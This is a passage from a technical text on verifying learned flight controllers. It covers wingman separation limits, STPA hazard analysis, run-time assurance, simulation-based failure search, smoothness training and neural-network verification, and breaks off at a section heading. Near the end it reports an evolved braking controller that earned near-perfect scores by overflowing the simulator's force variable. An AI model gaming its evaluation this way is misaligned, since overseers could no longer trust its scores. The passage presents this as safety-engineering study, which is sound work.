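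- Within the same distance, the wingman should fly no higher than the leader, so that its pilot can keep the leader in sight.
- Between 300 and 100 feet, it should close at less than 10 feet per second and avoid abrupt manoeuvres.
- It should stay 50 feet away from the path the leader has flown in the past minute.

They also turned the rules into formulas. For the gap between tail and nose, let $s$ be the horizontal distance between the reference points of the two aircraft, and let $\theta$ be the angle between a line straight back from the leader and a line to the wingman. The gap is

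$$s\cos|\theta|-L_{\text{lead}}-L_{\text{follow}},$$

where the two lengths run from each aircraft's reference point to the leader's tail and the wingman's nose. If both are 25 feet, a wingman 200 feet away at 45 degrees has a gap of 91 feet and satisfies the rule. At 70 degrees the gap is 18 feet, and it breaks the rule without having come any closer.

The designers intended to use the soft constraints in training, where a penalty discourages breaches but does not prevent them. A breach becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, so testers should record how long the wingman broke each rule as well as how often.

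### Measuring success separately from safety

Have Leash defines success by a point that moves with the leader, at a chosen distance and angle behind it. If $d_R$ is the wingman's distance from that point, the rejoin succeeds when

$$d_R\le r\quad\text{and}\quad t\ge t_{\text{success}},$$

where $r$ is the allowed error and $t$ is how long the wingman has stayed within it. The holding time excludes a wingman that merely flies through the right place. The criterion contains no deadline, though, so a wingman that circled for an hour first would also pass. A test team that cares about speed would have to add a time limit.

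Safety needs to be measured separately from task performance, because a controller can stay within a safety limit without completing its task. For example, a wingman that flies level five miles from the leader never breaks the separation limit, but it also never joins the formation.

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a small delivery drone in simulation to fly through a forest, with a required separation of 0.25 metres from obstacles. In twenty runs past a single tree in still air, the drone reached the far side every time but broke the separation limit, which the success rate alone would not have shown.

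Senczyszyn and colleagues then added wind. The drone still succeeded in every run at 2.25 metres per second and in 95% of runs at 4.5, but in only 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. They concluded that it was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second, with obstacles like those in training. Their results don't support this well. They had listed the separation as a constraint the drone must satisfy, and the drone had violated it even without wind. With only twenty runs, even a perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. The wind figures help define an operating domain by showing where performance declines, but a safety bound would have to come from the separation data.

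Testers need to record whether each flight succeeded and whether it stayed within every limit, because separate success and safety rates don't show how many flights did both. If 90 of 100 flights succeed and 95 stay within every limit, the number that do both could be anything from 85 to 90. A single combined score would be worse than two separate rates, because a fast rejoin could offset a near miss.

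The planned tests for Have Leash would evaluate the safety system separately from the network's performance. A run-time assurance system, which monitors the flight and overrides the network near a limit, would handle collision avoidance and the geofence. The team would test this system on each limit separately and then on both together, sometimes with a scripted controller in place of the network. Other tests would measure how well the network performs the rejoin. The results should also include the number of interventions, since a network could appear safe only because the run-time assurance system kept correcting it.

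### Specifying outcomes or manoeuvres

The rejoin criterion specifies an outcome. An engineer could instead specify the manoeuvre, for example by requiring the aircraft to approach from behind at 45 degrees, close at 10 feet per second and level its wings 200 feet out. Observers could then see a deviation early, and testers would have far fewer possible flights to examine. However, the prescribed approach may be wrong for a situation the engineer did not consider. Prescribing it also removes much of the reason for training a network, because an ordinary autopilot can follow a prescribed path.

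If engineers specify only outcomes, the network can find better manoeuvres, but it can also exploit anything they left out. Clarke and colleagues had to close such loopholes in their descent task. Specifying only outcomes also neglects other people's need to predict what the aircraft will do. Hobbs and colleagues list a wingman manoeuvring in a way its leader did not expect among the possible causes of a collision, and such a collision could happen on a flight that had broken no limit until then.

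Have Leash's hard limits and success criterion specify outcomes, while its soft constraints encourage the wingman to approach slowly, from behind and below. This division seems sensible because the engineer restricts the manner of flying where a pilot has to see or predict what the wingman is doing, and leaves the rest to training.

### How STPA works

The limits so far came from obvious dangers. To find less obvious ones, the Have Leash team used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the method in full. Older methods such as fault tree analysis trace accidents back to failed components. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can also deal with emergent behaviour, which need not involve a failed component.

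The analysts begin with losses, which are outcomes that the people responsible will not accept. For Have Leash these were death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure of the mission. Next come hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss under bad enough conditions. A strong gust is not a hazard in this sense because it belongs to the environment, but flying too close to the leader is. Have Leash has six hazards:

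- flying too close to another aircraft or the terrain;
- losing control;
- leaving the permitted airspace;
- manoeuvring so violently that it harms the pilot or the airframe;
- losing the test data;
- not carrying out the planned operations.

Each hazard becomes a constraint when the analysts state its opposite. The last one covers the wingman that stays safely away and does nothing.

The analysts then draw a control diagram, showing which people and systems send commands and which receive information. In the Have Leash diagram, the network sends commands for pitch, roll, speed and yaw to the run-time assurance system. That system sends the commands, unchanged or modified, to a selector, which connects either these commands or the human pilot's to the aircraft. A separate monitor can switch the selector to the pilot. The aircraft returns position reports to all of them. Larger blocks represent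 the leader, the ground station and other traffic.

For every arrow in the diagram, the analysts ask how the command or message could be unsafe. STPA lists four ways, shown here with examples from the study.

| How a command or message can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given in the wrong context | The network sends a command that would take the wingman too close to the leader |
| Not given | Run-time assurance sends no correction when separation requires one |
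| Wrong duration | The leader's voice warning is too short to give enough detail |
| Wrong timing | Run-time assurance sends a correction too late because its calculation overran |

The definition of an unsafe control action (UCA) includes its context. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a short Japanese guide, repeats the handbook's example of an automatic brake that operates during a normal take-off. The same command is correct after landing. A complete UCA entry includes the source, the type of error, the command, the context and the hazard that could follow.

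Finally, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could occur, and write requirements to prevent them. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) shows that the wording of a requirement can follow almost directly from the unsafe action. The controller shall not give a command in a context where it is dangerous, and shall give it where its absence is dangerous.

The causes of failures are harder to find in a learned controller because analysts cannot read the reason for a command from its weights. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore split the drone's mission into phases, treated "avoid the obstacle" as a single action, and used simulated flights to find the conditions in which it went wrong. In medium wind, the drone sometimes turned too little and sometimes too much. They could link the failures to wind but could not identify what in the network produced them.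 They proposed more training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but have not yet reported whether these changes worked.

### One hazard from loss to requirement

The danger of a collision runs through the Have Leash analysis as follows.

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | Someone dies or is injured, or an aircraft is damaged |
| Hazard | The wingman is closer to the leader than the minimum separation |
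| Constraint | The wingman shall keep the minimum separation |
| Arrow in the control diagram | Network to run-time assurance |
| Unsafe control action | The network sends a command that would break the separation |
| Causal scenario | Training took no account of the safety constraints |
| Requirement | Train the network with penalties for soft constraints and envelope limits, with run-time assurance active, or both |

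An engineer can easily check this requirement by reading the reward and the training set-up, but meeting it does not prove that the wingman will keep its distance. The analysis therefore also requires, at the next arrow, that run-time assurance correct any command from the network that would break the separation.

Run-time assurance could itself send a bad command, for reasons unrelated to learning. The leader's position report might be wrong. Run-time assurance might send a speed in feet per second to a selector that expects knots, so that 300 feet per second becomes 300 knots (about 506 feet per second). An engineer might switch the system off and on again when the wingman is already too close. For this last case, Hobbs and colleagues require the cockpit interface to check the separation and warn the engineer before the system restarts.

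The analysis also led the team to change the design while changes were still easy to make. They added signals to the diagram, including ones that show the crew what the network is doing and record its inputs and outputs. They also found that, before each test, the interface must check that the wingman starts far enough from the leader and the geofence for run-time assurance to work.

### What the Have Leash analysis found

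The appendix of the study contains 69 different unsafe control actions and 86 numbered requirements. Hobbs and colleagues do not give these totals, and they describe the tables as work in progress. Forty-two of the unsafe actions and 42 of the requirements concern messages from the leader to the wingman, because the analysts treated each item in the messages separately, from position to remaining fuel. Only four unsafe actions concern the network's output, and three of these are a missing command, a badly timed command and a failure to record data.

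That leaves one entry for all the dangerous commands a network might send, including every harmful manoeuvre it could develop. The totals are therefore a poor guide to where the risk lies. STPA identifies the harm that could follow from a network's behaviour and the parts of the system that have to prevent it, but it does not predict what the network will learn to do.

There appears to be no published account of a Have Leash flight, but parts of the idea have flown separately on the X-62, one of the two aircraft the team considered. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that the Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA successfully tested machine-learning agents on the X-62. More recently, The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) described over 100 test points with an AI agent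 trained to evade missiles.

The closest published test of the override is by Singletary and colleagues. In September 2024 their software enforced load, altitude and geofence limits in fourteen tests over five flights, against a human pilot who deliberately tried to break them. The tests included no learned wingman and no leader to avoid. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) combines collision avoidance with a geofence, as Have Leash would have done, but only in simulation. Have Leash is therefore a good example of how to derive requirements, but there is no evidence yet that these requirements are sufficient.

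### Where limits and hazard lists go wrong

A set of limits can make the task impossible. Suppose the rejoin point is 150 feet from the leader and the wingman may be up to 30 feet from that point. A successful wingman is then between 120 and 180 feet from the leader. A minimum separation of 100 feet is compatible with this criterion, but a minimum of 140 feet rules out some successful positions, and a minimum of 200 feet rules out all of them. Engineers can find such contradictions by comparing the numbers before training starts. Training would not reveal them as clearly, because the network would learn either to break the limit or to fail the task, depending on which lost less reward.

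Limits can also be achievable but so cautious that they interfere with the task. Singletary and colleagues give this as a drawback of conventional safety trips, which take control away completely when the aircraft reaches a threshold. Have Leash includes a requirement that run-time assurance intervene only when necessary. Hobbs and colleagues leave open how many needless or missed interventions would be acceptable. A test team would have to set both numbers before it could check the requirement.

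A different mistake is to write a limit that the aircraft satisfies until it is too late to act. Suppose the minimum separation is 100 feet and the wingman is 200 feet behind the leader, closing at 60 feet per second. If it can only slow down, at 10 feet per second every second, it needs

$$\frac{60^2}{2\times 10}=180\ \text{feet}$$

to stop closing, and it has 100. It is within its limit and certain to break it. At this distance the fastest closing speed from which it can recover is $\sqrt{2\times10\times100}$, or about 45 feet per second. The limit therefore has to combine distance with speed, and the mathematics of safe sets extends the same reasoning to turning, climbing and several limits at once.

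The hardest errors to find are hazards that nobody thought of. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards, and the same is true of STPA in general. Have Leash assumes that the pilots or the ground crew will notice if conditions go outside the foreseeable range, and that the pilots will then take control and end the test. That is reasonable for two crewed aircraft in clear daylight over a test range, but much less so for a drone flying alone or for a change that nobody can see from a cockpit.

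The four types of unsafe command help organise the search, but the analysts still have to supply the contexts. For the net-carrying pursuer described earlier, "not given" would have led them to ask when the network might fail to command an interception, but someone would still have had to think of a target that hovers.

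## Searching simulations for behaviour nobody specified

A hazard analysis covers only the situations the analysts think of. Simulation can reveal others, because an engineer can fly the learned controller through a huge number of conditions and observe its behaviour. The simplest approach is to choose the conditions at random, but a well-trained controller seldom fails badly, so researchers have developed algorithms that search for failures more efficiently.

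| Method | What the algorithm looks for | Does it give a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | Failures, in the proportions expected in service | Yes |
| Importance sampling | Failures, by drawing dangerous conditions more often | Yes, after a correction |
| Falsification | The flight with the worst safety margin | No |
| Adaptive stress testing | The likeliest flight that ends in failure | No |

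### What random simulation costs

Random simulation starts from a probability model of the gusts, sensor errors and other traffic that the aircraft will meet. The computer draws one set of conditions from the model, flies the controller through it, records whether it failed, and repeats. If $k$ of $N$ runs fail, the estimated failure probability is $k/N$. When the true probability is $P$, the standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{P(1-P)/N}$. For a standard error equal to a fraction $r$ of $P$, the number of runs has to be

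$$N=\frac{1-P}{r^2P}.$$

With $P=10^{-6}$ per run and $r=0.1$, this comes to about 100 million runs, of which about 100 would fail. The estimate would then be within 10% of the true value about two times in three. Getting within 10% of it 95% of the time would take about 384 million runs.

The simulator's speed determines whether this is practical. At ten seconds a run, 100 million runs are 32 years of flying. A simulator as fast as the one that trained the net-carrying pursuer would take about three days, while a detailed one running in real time would take the full 32 years. A failure a thousand times rarer needs a thousand times as many runs, much the same difficulty as with test hours. If the probability model makes gusts too gentle, more runs will not correct it.

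### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they would occur in service, then giving each failure less weight to compensate. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of conditions $x$ in service and $g(x)$ the density from which the computer actually draws them. The estimate is

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ fails}]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)} .$$

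Suppose a controller fails whenever an upward gust exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens about once in a million runs. If the computer draws gusts from a bell curve centred on 4.75 instead of zero, half the runs fail. The computer then gives each failure a very small weight, to correct for having made strong gusts more common. Estimating the failure rate with a 10% standard error takes about 540 runs this way, instead of 100 million.

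Unlike the engineer in this example, we usually don't know where the failures are. One common solution is the cross-entropy method. The computer runs a batch of simulations, keeps those that came closest to failure, adjusts $g$ to produce more like them, and repeats.

This can give a badly wrong estimate if there is more than one way to fail. Suppose the controller in the example also fails in downward gusts of the same strength. The true failure probability is then two in a million, but a sampler centred on upward gusts will almost never draw a strong downward one. The estimate will be one in a million, with a small error bar. Engineers therefore need to search widely for failures before they trust the estimate.

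### Falsification

Falsification is an automated search for conditions under which a stated requirement is broken. It uses the kind of margin that engineers write for hard limits, which is negative when the aircraft breaks the limit. If $M(x)$ is the smallest margin during a flight in conditions $x$, the search tries to solve

$$\min_x M(x).$$

The computer simulates a flight, calculates its smallest margin, and passes the result to an optimisation algorithm, which proposes new conditions. This repeats until the margin falls below zero or the computing time runs out. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) mentions simulated annealing as one such algorithm. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse result so that it can escape a local optimum.

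The three-neuron network from the discussion of test coverage rolled the aircraft towards level at right banks of up to 60 degrees, and further right beyond that. Suppose the controller must never roll the aircraft further right when it is already banked right. The margin is the commanded roll rate towards level, which is 10 degrees per second at 10 degrees of bank, rises to 40 at 40 degrees, then falls to zero at 60 and becomes negative. A search that starts at 45 degrees and always moves towards a smaller margin will find the fault. If it starts at 10 degrees, it will move towards level flight, where the margin is zero, and stop there. Starting from many different conditions makes the search less likely to miss the fault, but a search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists.

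### Adaptive stress testing

The worst margin often comes from absurd conditions. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, causing a collision that no controller could avoid. Adaptive stress testing looks for the likeliest failure instead. A second learning algorithm controls the disturbances and tries to make the system fail in the most plausible way. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ the state of the simulation, its objective is

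$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to the run ending in failure.}$$

The algorithm receives a reward of $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$ at each step, so the reward is lower for unusual disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the algorithm also receives a penalty proportional to the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing. This penalty guides the search before it has found any failure.

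Suppose an aircraft breaks its altitude limit if the gusts over four steps add up to six standard deviations. A single gust of six standard deviations would cause this, as would four gusts of 1.5. If gusts follow a bell curve, the sequence of four has about 730,000 times the probability density of the single large gust, so the algorithm will rank it higher. It is also more useful to a designer, because several moderate gusts in a row are a realistic problem.

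Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a branching record of the disturbances it has tried. In each iteration it follows a promising branch, giving some preference to those it has tried less often, and adds a new disturbance at the end. It then completes the run with random disturbances and uses the score to update the branches it followed. The algorithm needs no access to the inside of the simulator. It only sets the seeds of the random number generator, so engineers can replay any failure exactly with the same seeds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes the same loop and gives trust region policy optimisation, another reinforcement learning algorithm, as an alternative to tree search.

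Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is not a neural network, but the method would work the same way on one. They defined a failure as two aircraft coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. They searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with starting positions from a statistical model of American radar data, and found failures in 18. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 failures.

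Some of the failures with three aircraft were emergent. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three received conflicting messages from the other two. The system then instructed all three to climb at the same rate, so they converged without gaining any vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it independently, which is good evidence that the method can expose real faults in how aircraft interact.

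The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a conflict and the search algorithm chose what happened next. In the other 82 encounters, either no failure was possible or the search missed it. The search could not have found a failure caused by a noisy sensor or by a pilot who never complied, because the simulated sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay. In some of the failures it found, a pilot manoeuvred against the advice during that delay.

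The most likely failure may be minor, so *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) changes the search's reward to account for severity as well as likelihood.

### Does a hesitant drone fly less safely?

A search can also target odd behaviour directly. *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) studied whether simulated drones that hesitate are more likely to fly dangerously. The study tested the obstacle-avoidance module of PX4, an open-source autopilot. This module is conventional software, but the researchers judged it only by its output, as one could judge a learned controller.

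The search placed two box-shaped obstacles in the drone's path, then repeatedly moved, resized and rotated one of them. It ran each layout nine times because the simulation is partly random, so the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. The search favoured layouts that brought the drone close to the obstacles and layouts in which the nine flights took very different paths. It produced about 5,000 flights.

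Three of the researchers then labelled 189 flights from this search and 542 from an earlier version that searched only for small distances to obstacles. They called a flight uncertain if the drone moved erratically, and unsafe if it came within a metre of an obstacle or took an obviously risky path within three metres of one.

| Label | New search | Earlier search |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and erratic | 16 | 123 |
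| Unsafe but steady | 9 | 15 |
| Safe but erratic | 16 | 43 |
| Safe and steady | 148 | 361 |

Half of the erratic flights in the new set were unsafe, as were 74% of those in the earlier set. Erratic movement is therefore a useful warning sign. Steady flight does not reliably indicate safety, however, because 24 of the 163 unsafe flights (about 15%) showed no significant hesitation.

These proportions do not describe ordinary flying, since the search was designed to make the layouts difficult. The same people judged both safety and steadiness from the same plots, so one judgement may have influenced the other. Khatiri and colleagues' confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat repeated flights through one layout as independent.

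The team also trained a network to recognise erratic flight from the drone's heading alone. When it raised an alarm, the flight was erratic at least 90% of the time in both sets, but unsafe only 43% of the time in the new set and 74% in the earlier one. On average, the first alarm came more than 40 seconds before the drone was within a metre of an obstacle. An engineer could use such a detector to choose which simulated flights to review, even though it is a poor predictor of whether they are safe.

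### Grouping flights for review

Falsification and adaptive stress testing find only what the engineer has defined as a failure, so somebody also has to check ordinary flights for unexpected behaviour that breaks no requirement. Nobody can carefully watch thousands of flights, so a practical solution is to group similar ones and review a few from each group.

Grouping requires a measure of how different two flights are. Comparing them second by second works badly, because two flights with the same manoeuvre at slightly different times will look unrelated. Dynamic time warping, which Khatiri and colleagues used to measure how much repeated flights differed, allows the computer to stretch parts of either flight to line them up. For two recordings $a$ and $b$, it calculates

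$$D_{i,j}=|a_i-b_j|+\min\left(D_{i-1,j},\ D_{i,j-1},\ D_{i-1,j-1}\right),$$

and the final value of $D$ is the distance between them. Suppose one aircraft's bank angle is 0, 0, 10, 20 and 20 degrees over five seconds, and another's is 0, 10, 20, 20 and 20. The second-by-second differences add up to 20 degrees, but the warped distance is zero because both aircraft performed the same roll. This is helpful for recognising manoeuvres. It would be misleading if rolling a second late caused a collision, so reviewers also need to see each flight's safety margins.

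An engineer could review a typical flight from each group and the one with the smallest margin. Very small groups deserve extra attention because a rare behaviour may appear in only a few flights.

Lee and colleagues grouped their collisions by hand and found several recurring patterns, such as aircraft that crossed in altitude before the pilot had responded to the first warning. Most collisions had several causes, so the groups were useful descriptions rather than complete explanations. Lee and colleagues also mention an algorithm that can group collisions automatically.

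The measurements used to compare simulated flights determine which behaviours a reviewer can find. Two aircraft may follow nearly the same path while one holds its rudder still and the other swings it from side to side. Grouping flights by position alone would put these two together, so the comparison should also include control-surface deflections and rates of rotation.

### A rudder that kept swinging

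Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), at Delft University of Technology, encountered this kind of habit in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*. They trained a network to operate the throttle and control surfaces of a fixed-wing aircraft weighing just under three kilograms. The network swung the rudder continuously, and the aircraft yawed visibly back and forth even with its wings level. This happened in both simulation and real flight, but a simulator error could still be the reason the network learned to do it.

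The researchers tested several explanations:

- The yawing might have helped the aircraft estimate distance with its camera. They replaced the noisy simulated camera with a perfect one, which almost eliminated the position error, but the oscillation did not change.
- The rudder might have acted as an airbrake. The aircraft flew at similar speeds with and without the oscillation.
- An error in the training simulator made turning too hard, and the rudder might have compensated for it. This seemed unlikely, because removing the rudder harmed performance less in the faulty simulator than in the corrected one.

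The size of the swing depended on one of the network's inputs, an estimate of distance. Feeding the network a false distance made the swing grow or shrink to match it, whatever the real distance was. This doesn't explain what the network gained from the swing.

In the most useful experiment, Van Hamersveld and colleagues replaced the learned rudder commands with a conventional control loop that keeps the aircraft from slipping sideways. The task success rate did not fall significantly. Removing the rudder altogether did reduce performance, so the aircraft apparently needed some rudder control but not the oscillation.

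A substitution test like this can show that a behaviour is unnecessary under the conditions tested, but not why it developed or whether it would have helped in other conditions, such as stronger wind or a damaged wing. The result is still useful because an engineer can remove a behaviour without understanding it, provided that the aircraft flies safely afterwards. But the network learned its other commands while it was also operating the rudder, so the combination of network and conventional loop is a new controller and needs its own tests.

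Van Hamersveld and colleagues suspected that the oscillation increased some part of the reward, but they could not confirm this. Earlier versions of the controller, trained with a less strict penalty on high angles of attack, oscillated the elevator instead, driving it continuously to its limits. Moving the elevator pitches the nose up and down, which changes the angle of attack. Moving the rudder mainly changes the sideslip, and the reward contains no term for sideslip. A stricter penalty on angle of attack would therefore discourage elevator oscillation but barely affect rudder oscillation, which may explain the change.

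For example, suppose an oscillation earns 0.05 points per step, whichever surface produces it, and the penalty is 0.01 for using the elevator and 0.03 for using the rudder. The network gains most by using the elevator. If the designer raises the elevator penalty to 0.20, the rudder becomes the better choice, with a net gain of 0.02. The oscillation disappears only if the penalty for every way of producing it exceeds 0.05, or if the designer finds and removes the benefit.

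This explanation fits the Delft observations, but nobody has tested it directly. The team trained more than 120 controllers, and other settings may have changed along with the penalty. A proper test would be to train several controllers that differed only in the angle-of-attack penalty, then several more with a penalty on sideslip. If the oscillation moved to yet another control surface, that would be strong evidence that the network was gaining something from it.

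### Training for smooth control

Many learned controllers jitter even when jittering brings no benefit. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, reproduced the problem in a simple task. The controller receives the gap between its position and a goal, and chooses how far to move. The ideal move equals the gap, but controllers produced by standard training almost always made the largest move in one direction or the other. A controller that can only move by 1 and starts 0.3 short of the goal will overshoot by 0.7, return to 0.3 short, and repeat this indefinitely.

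Their solution, called CAPS, adds two penalties to the quantity that training maximises:

$$J_{\text{CAPS}}=J-\lambda_T\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\rVert-\lambda_S\lVert\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\rVert .$$

Here $J$ is the usual objective and $\pi(s)$ is the network's command in state $s$. The temporal penalty, weighted by $\lambda_T$, discourages large changes in the command from one step to the next. The spatial penalty, weighted by $\lambda_S$, compares the commands for the present state and a slightly altered copy, $\bar s_t$, to discourage large responses to small differences such as sensor noise. Both penalties act directly on the network's output, whereas a smoothness term in the reward affects the network only through the algorithm's estimates of future reward.

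On a real quadrotor, CAPS cut power consumption by almost 80% compared with an earlier learned controller, which had a carefully tuned reward but could make the motors overheat. However, smoother control reduces performance in some tasks. On a benchmark in which the controller swings up a pendulum, one algorithm's smoothness score improved by about 85%, but its reward fell from −146 to −188 because it reached the goal more slowly. A flight controller with the same tendency might respond too slowly to a gust.

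The problem has also appeared in more recent flights of real aircraft. *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares smoothness terms on a quadrotor carrying a suspended load and reports left-right jitter that made the flight unstable.

Researchers disagree about where jitter comes from and which penalty is needed. Mysore and colleagues expected the spatial penalty to be important for moving a controller from simulation to a real aircraft. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the temporal penalty can do both jobs. If two different states lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both commands towards the command given there. Writing the commands as $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a'$,

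$$|a_1-a_2|\le|a_1-a'|+|a_2-a'|,$$

so the two commands must also be close to each other. This argument covers only states with a shared successor, and the wider effect rests on experiments. Ahn and colleagues found that a temporal penalty that increases gradually during training reduced oscillation substantially in simulation and in the real world without harming performance.

Another approach changes what the temporal penalty measures. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) penalises second-order differences, $a_{t+1}-2a_t+a_{t-1}$. The penalty is zero when a control surface moves at a steady rate and large when it suddenly reverses. This seems well suited to aircraft, which sometimes need a large control movement but rarely need one that reverses at every step.

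*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (2026) traces the problem to the network that estimates future reward during training, which is separate from the controller. If this estimate is highest for very different commands in neighbouring states, the controller will learn to jump between them. Correcting the estimator alone made the commands about as smooth as penalties on the controller did. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) also suggests that some earlier methods worked indirectly, by smoothing this estimate.

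None of these methods would necessarily have prevented the Delft rudder's oscillation, because a slow oscillation can be smooth. The Delft reward already contained a smoothness penalty, which was the sum of the squared changes in the four commands since the previous step, divided by 16 and multiplied by 1.5. Suppose the rudder swings smoothly through its full travel and back once a second, with 50 commands per second. The average penalty is about 0.0007 per step, compared with a reward of up to 1 for progress on the task. If the rudder instead jumped from one limit to the other at every step, the penalty would be 0.375 per step. The penalty therefore strongly discourages rapid jitter but barely discourages slow swinging.

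### Checking the corrected controller

Any correction can introduce new failures, so engineers have to search again after retraining. Lee and colleagues developed a version of adaptive stress testing for this purpose. It simulates the old and new systems in parallel and rewards disturbances that cause the new one to fail but not the old one.

Researchers used a simulation search to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system it was designed to replace. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 flight paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS did not. A search for the reverse found 39 on which only TCAS failed. In one of the ACAS X failures, TCAS avoided the collision because it warned the pilots earlier. ACAS X warns later to reduce unnecessary alerts. This helps in most encounters but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing fast and turning, a trade-off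 that an average failure rate would not have shown.

A similar comparison of a controller before and after smoothness training would be a good way to find gusts that the old controller survived by reacting violently but the smoother one does not survive.

### When the simulator is wrong

Training rewards a controller for whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that exploits the simulator's errors. In the 1990s, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design the controller for an aircraft-arresting system, which brakes a landing aircraft with a cable. The algorithm repeatedly copied and varied the programs with the best scores, and gentle braking scored well. Some programs earned nearly perfect scores by braking so violently that the force became too large for the simulator to store. The number overflowed, much as a counter that can hold values up to 65,535 returns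 to zero at 65,536, and the simulator registered almost no force. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) describes the case.

An engineer could have found the error by inspecting the braking commands, or by making the simulator stop whenever a force exceeded what the airframe could survive. More simulated landings would not have exposed it, because each one would also have received an excellent score.

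The Delft simulator had a less dramatic error. Its code mixed up acceleration relative to the ground with acceleration relative to the turning aircraft, which added a false force against every turn. At 25 metres per second, turning at half a radian per second requires a sideways acceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared. The error doubled this, so turning was about twice as hard as it should have been. Van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered the error only after their flight tests. The controller had still flown successfully, so a successful flight does not prove that the simulator was correct.

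Search algorithms exploit such errors too. A falsifier may report a failure that depends on impossible physics, and it may miss a real failure that the simulator's errors hide. Replaying the important flights in a simulator that another team wrote independently would catch many coding mistakes. It would not catch a mistake that both teams copied from the same aerodynamic data, which is one reason to measure how the real aircraft's flight differs from the simulation.

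## Proving limits on what the network can command

A proof can cover every input in a stated region, while simulation shows only how the controller behaves in the flights that someone ran. Simulation can miss a fault that occupies a tiny part of a network's input range. Three neurons can produce a spike in the output across one millionth of the range, and a million random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. If the spike breaks a limit, no sound method can prove that the output stays within that limit.

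### Bounding a network with two neurons

Suppose a network receives an error $e$ between −1 and 1 and calculates

$$h_1=\max(0,2e),\qquad h_2=\max(0,-2e),\qquad u=h_1+h_2 .$$

An engineer wants to prove that the command $u$ never exceeds 3. Here the network simplifies to $u=2|e|$, which ranges from 0 to 2, so the claim is correct. Nobody can simplify a network with thousands of neurons this way, so verification tools calculate bounds one layer at a time.

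The simplest method replaces each number with an interval. Since $2e$ lies between −2 and 2, $h_1$ lies between 0 and 2, and so does $h_2$. Their sum therefore lies between 0 and 4, which is not enough to prove a limit of 3. The bound is loose because the calculation allows both neurons to reach 2 together, which would require $e$ to be both 1 and −1. Interval bounds can be too wide but never too narrow, so a network that passes the check is proven to stay within the limit, but one that fails may still do so.

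Splitting the input region tightens the bound. When $e$ is between −1 and 0, $h_1$ is zero and $h_2$ is at most 2, so $u$ is at most 2. The same bound holds between 0 and 1 with the neurons exchanged, so the two calculations together prove the limit.

Another approach tracks how each neuron depends on $e$. The graph of $h_1$ never rises above the straight line joining its end points, so $h_1\le 1+e$, and likewise $h_2\le 1-e$. Adding these gives $u\le 2$ without splitting. The tool that won a 2025 verification competition combines linear bounds of this kind with splitting (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

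The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each input into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs and a trillion for twelve. A tool can instead split on the neurons, because a network of this type becomes linear once we know which neurons are on. But 300 neurons have about $2\times10^{90}$ on-off combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

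### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

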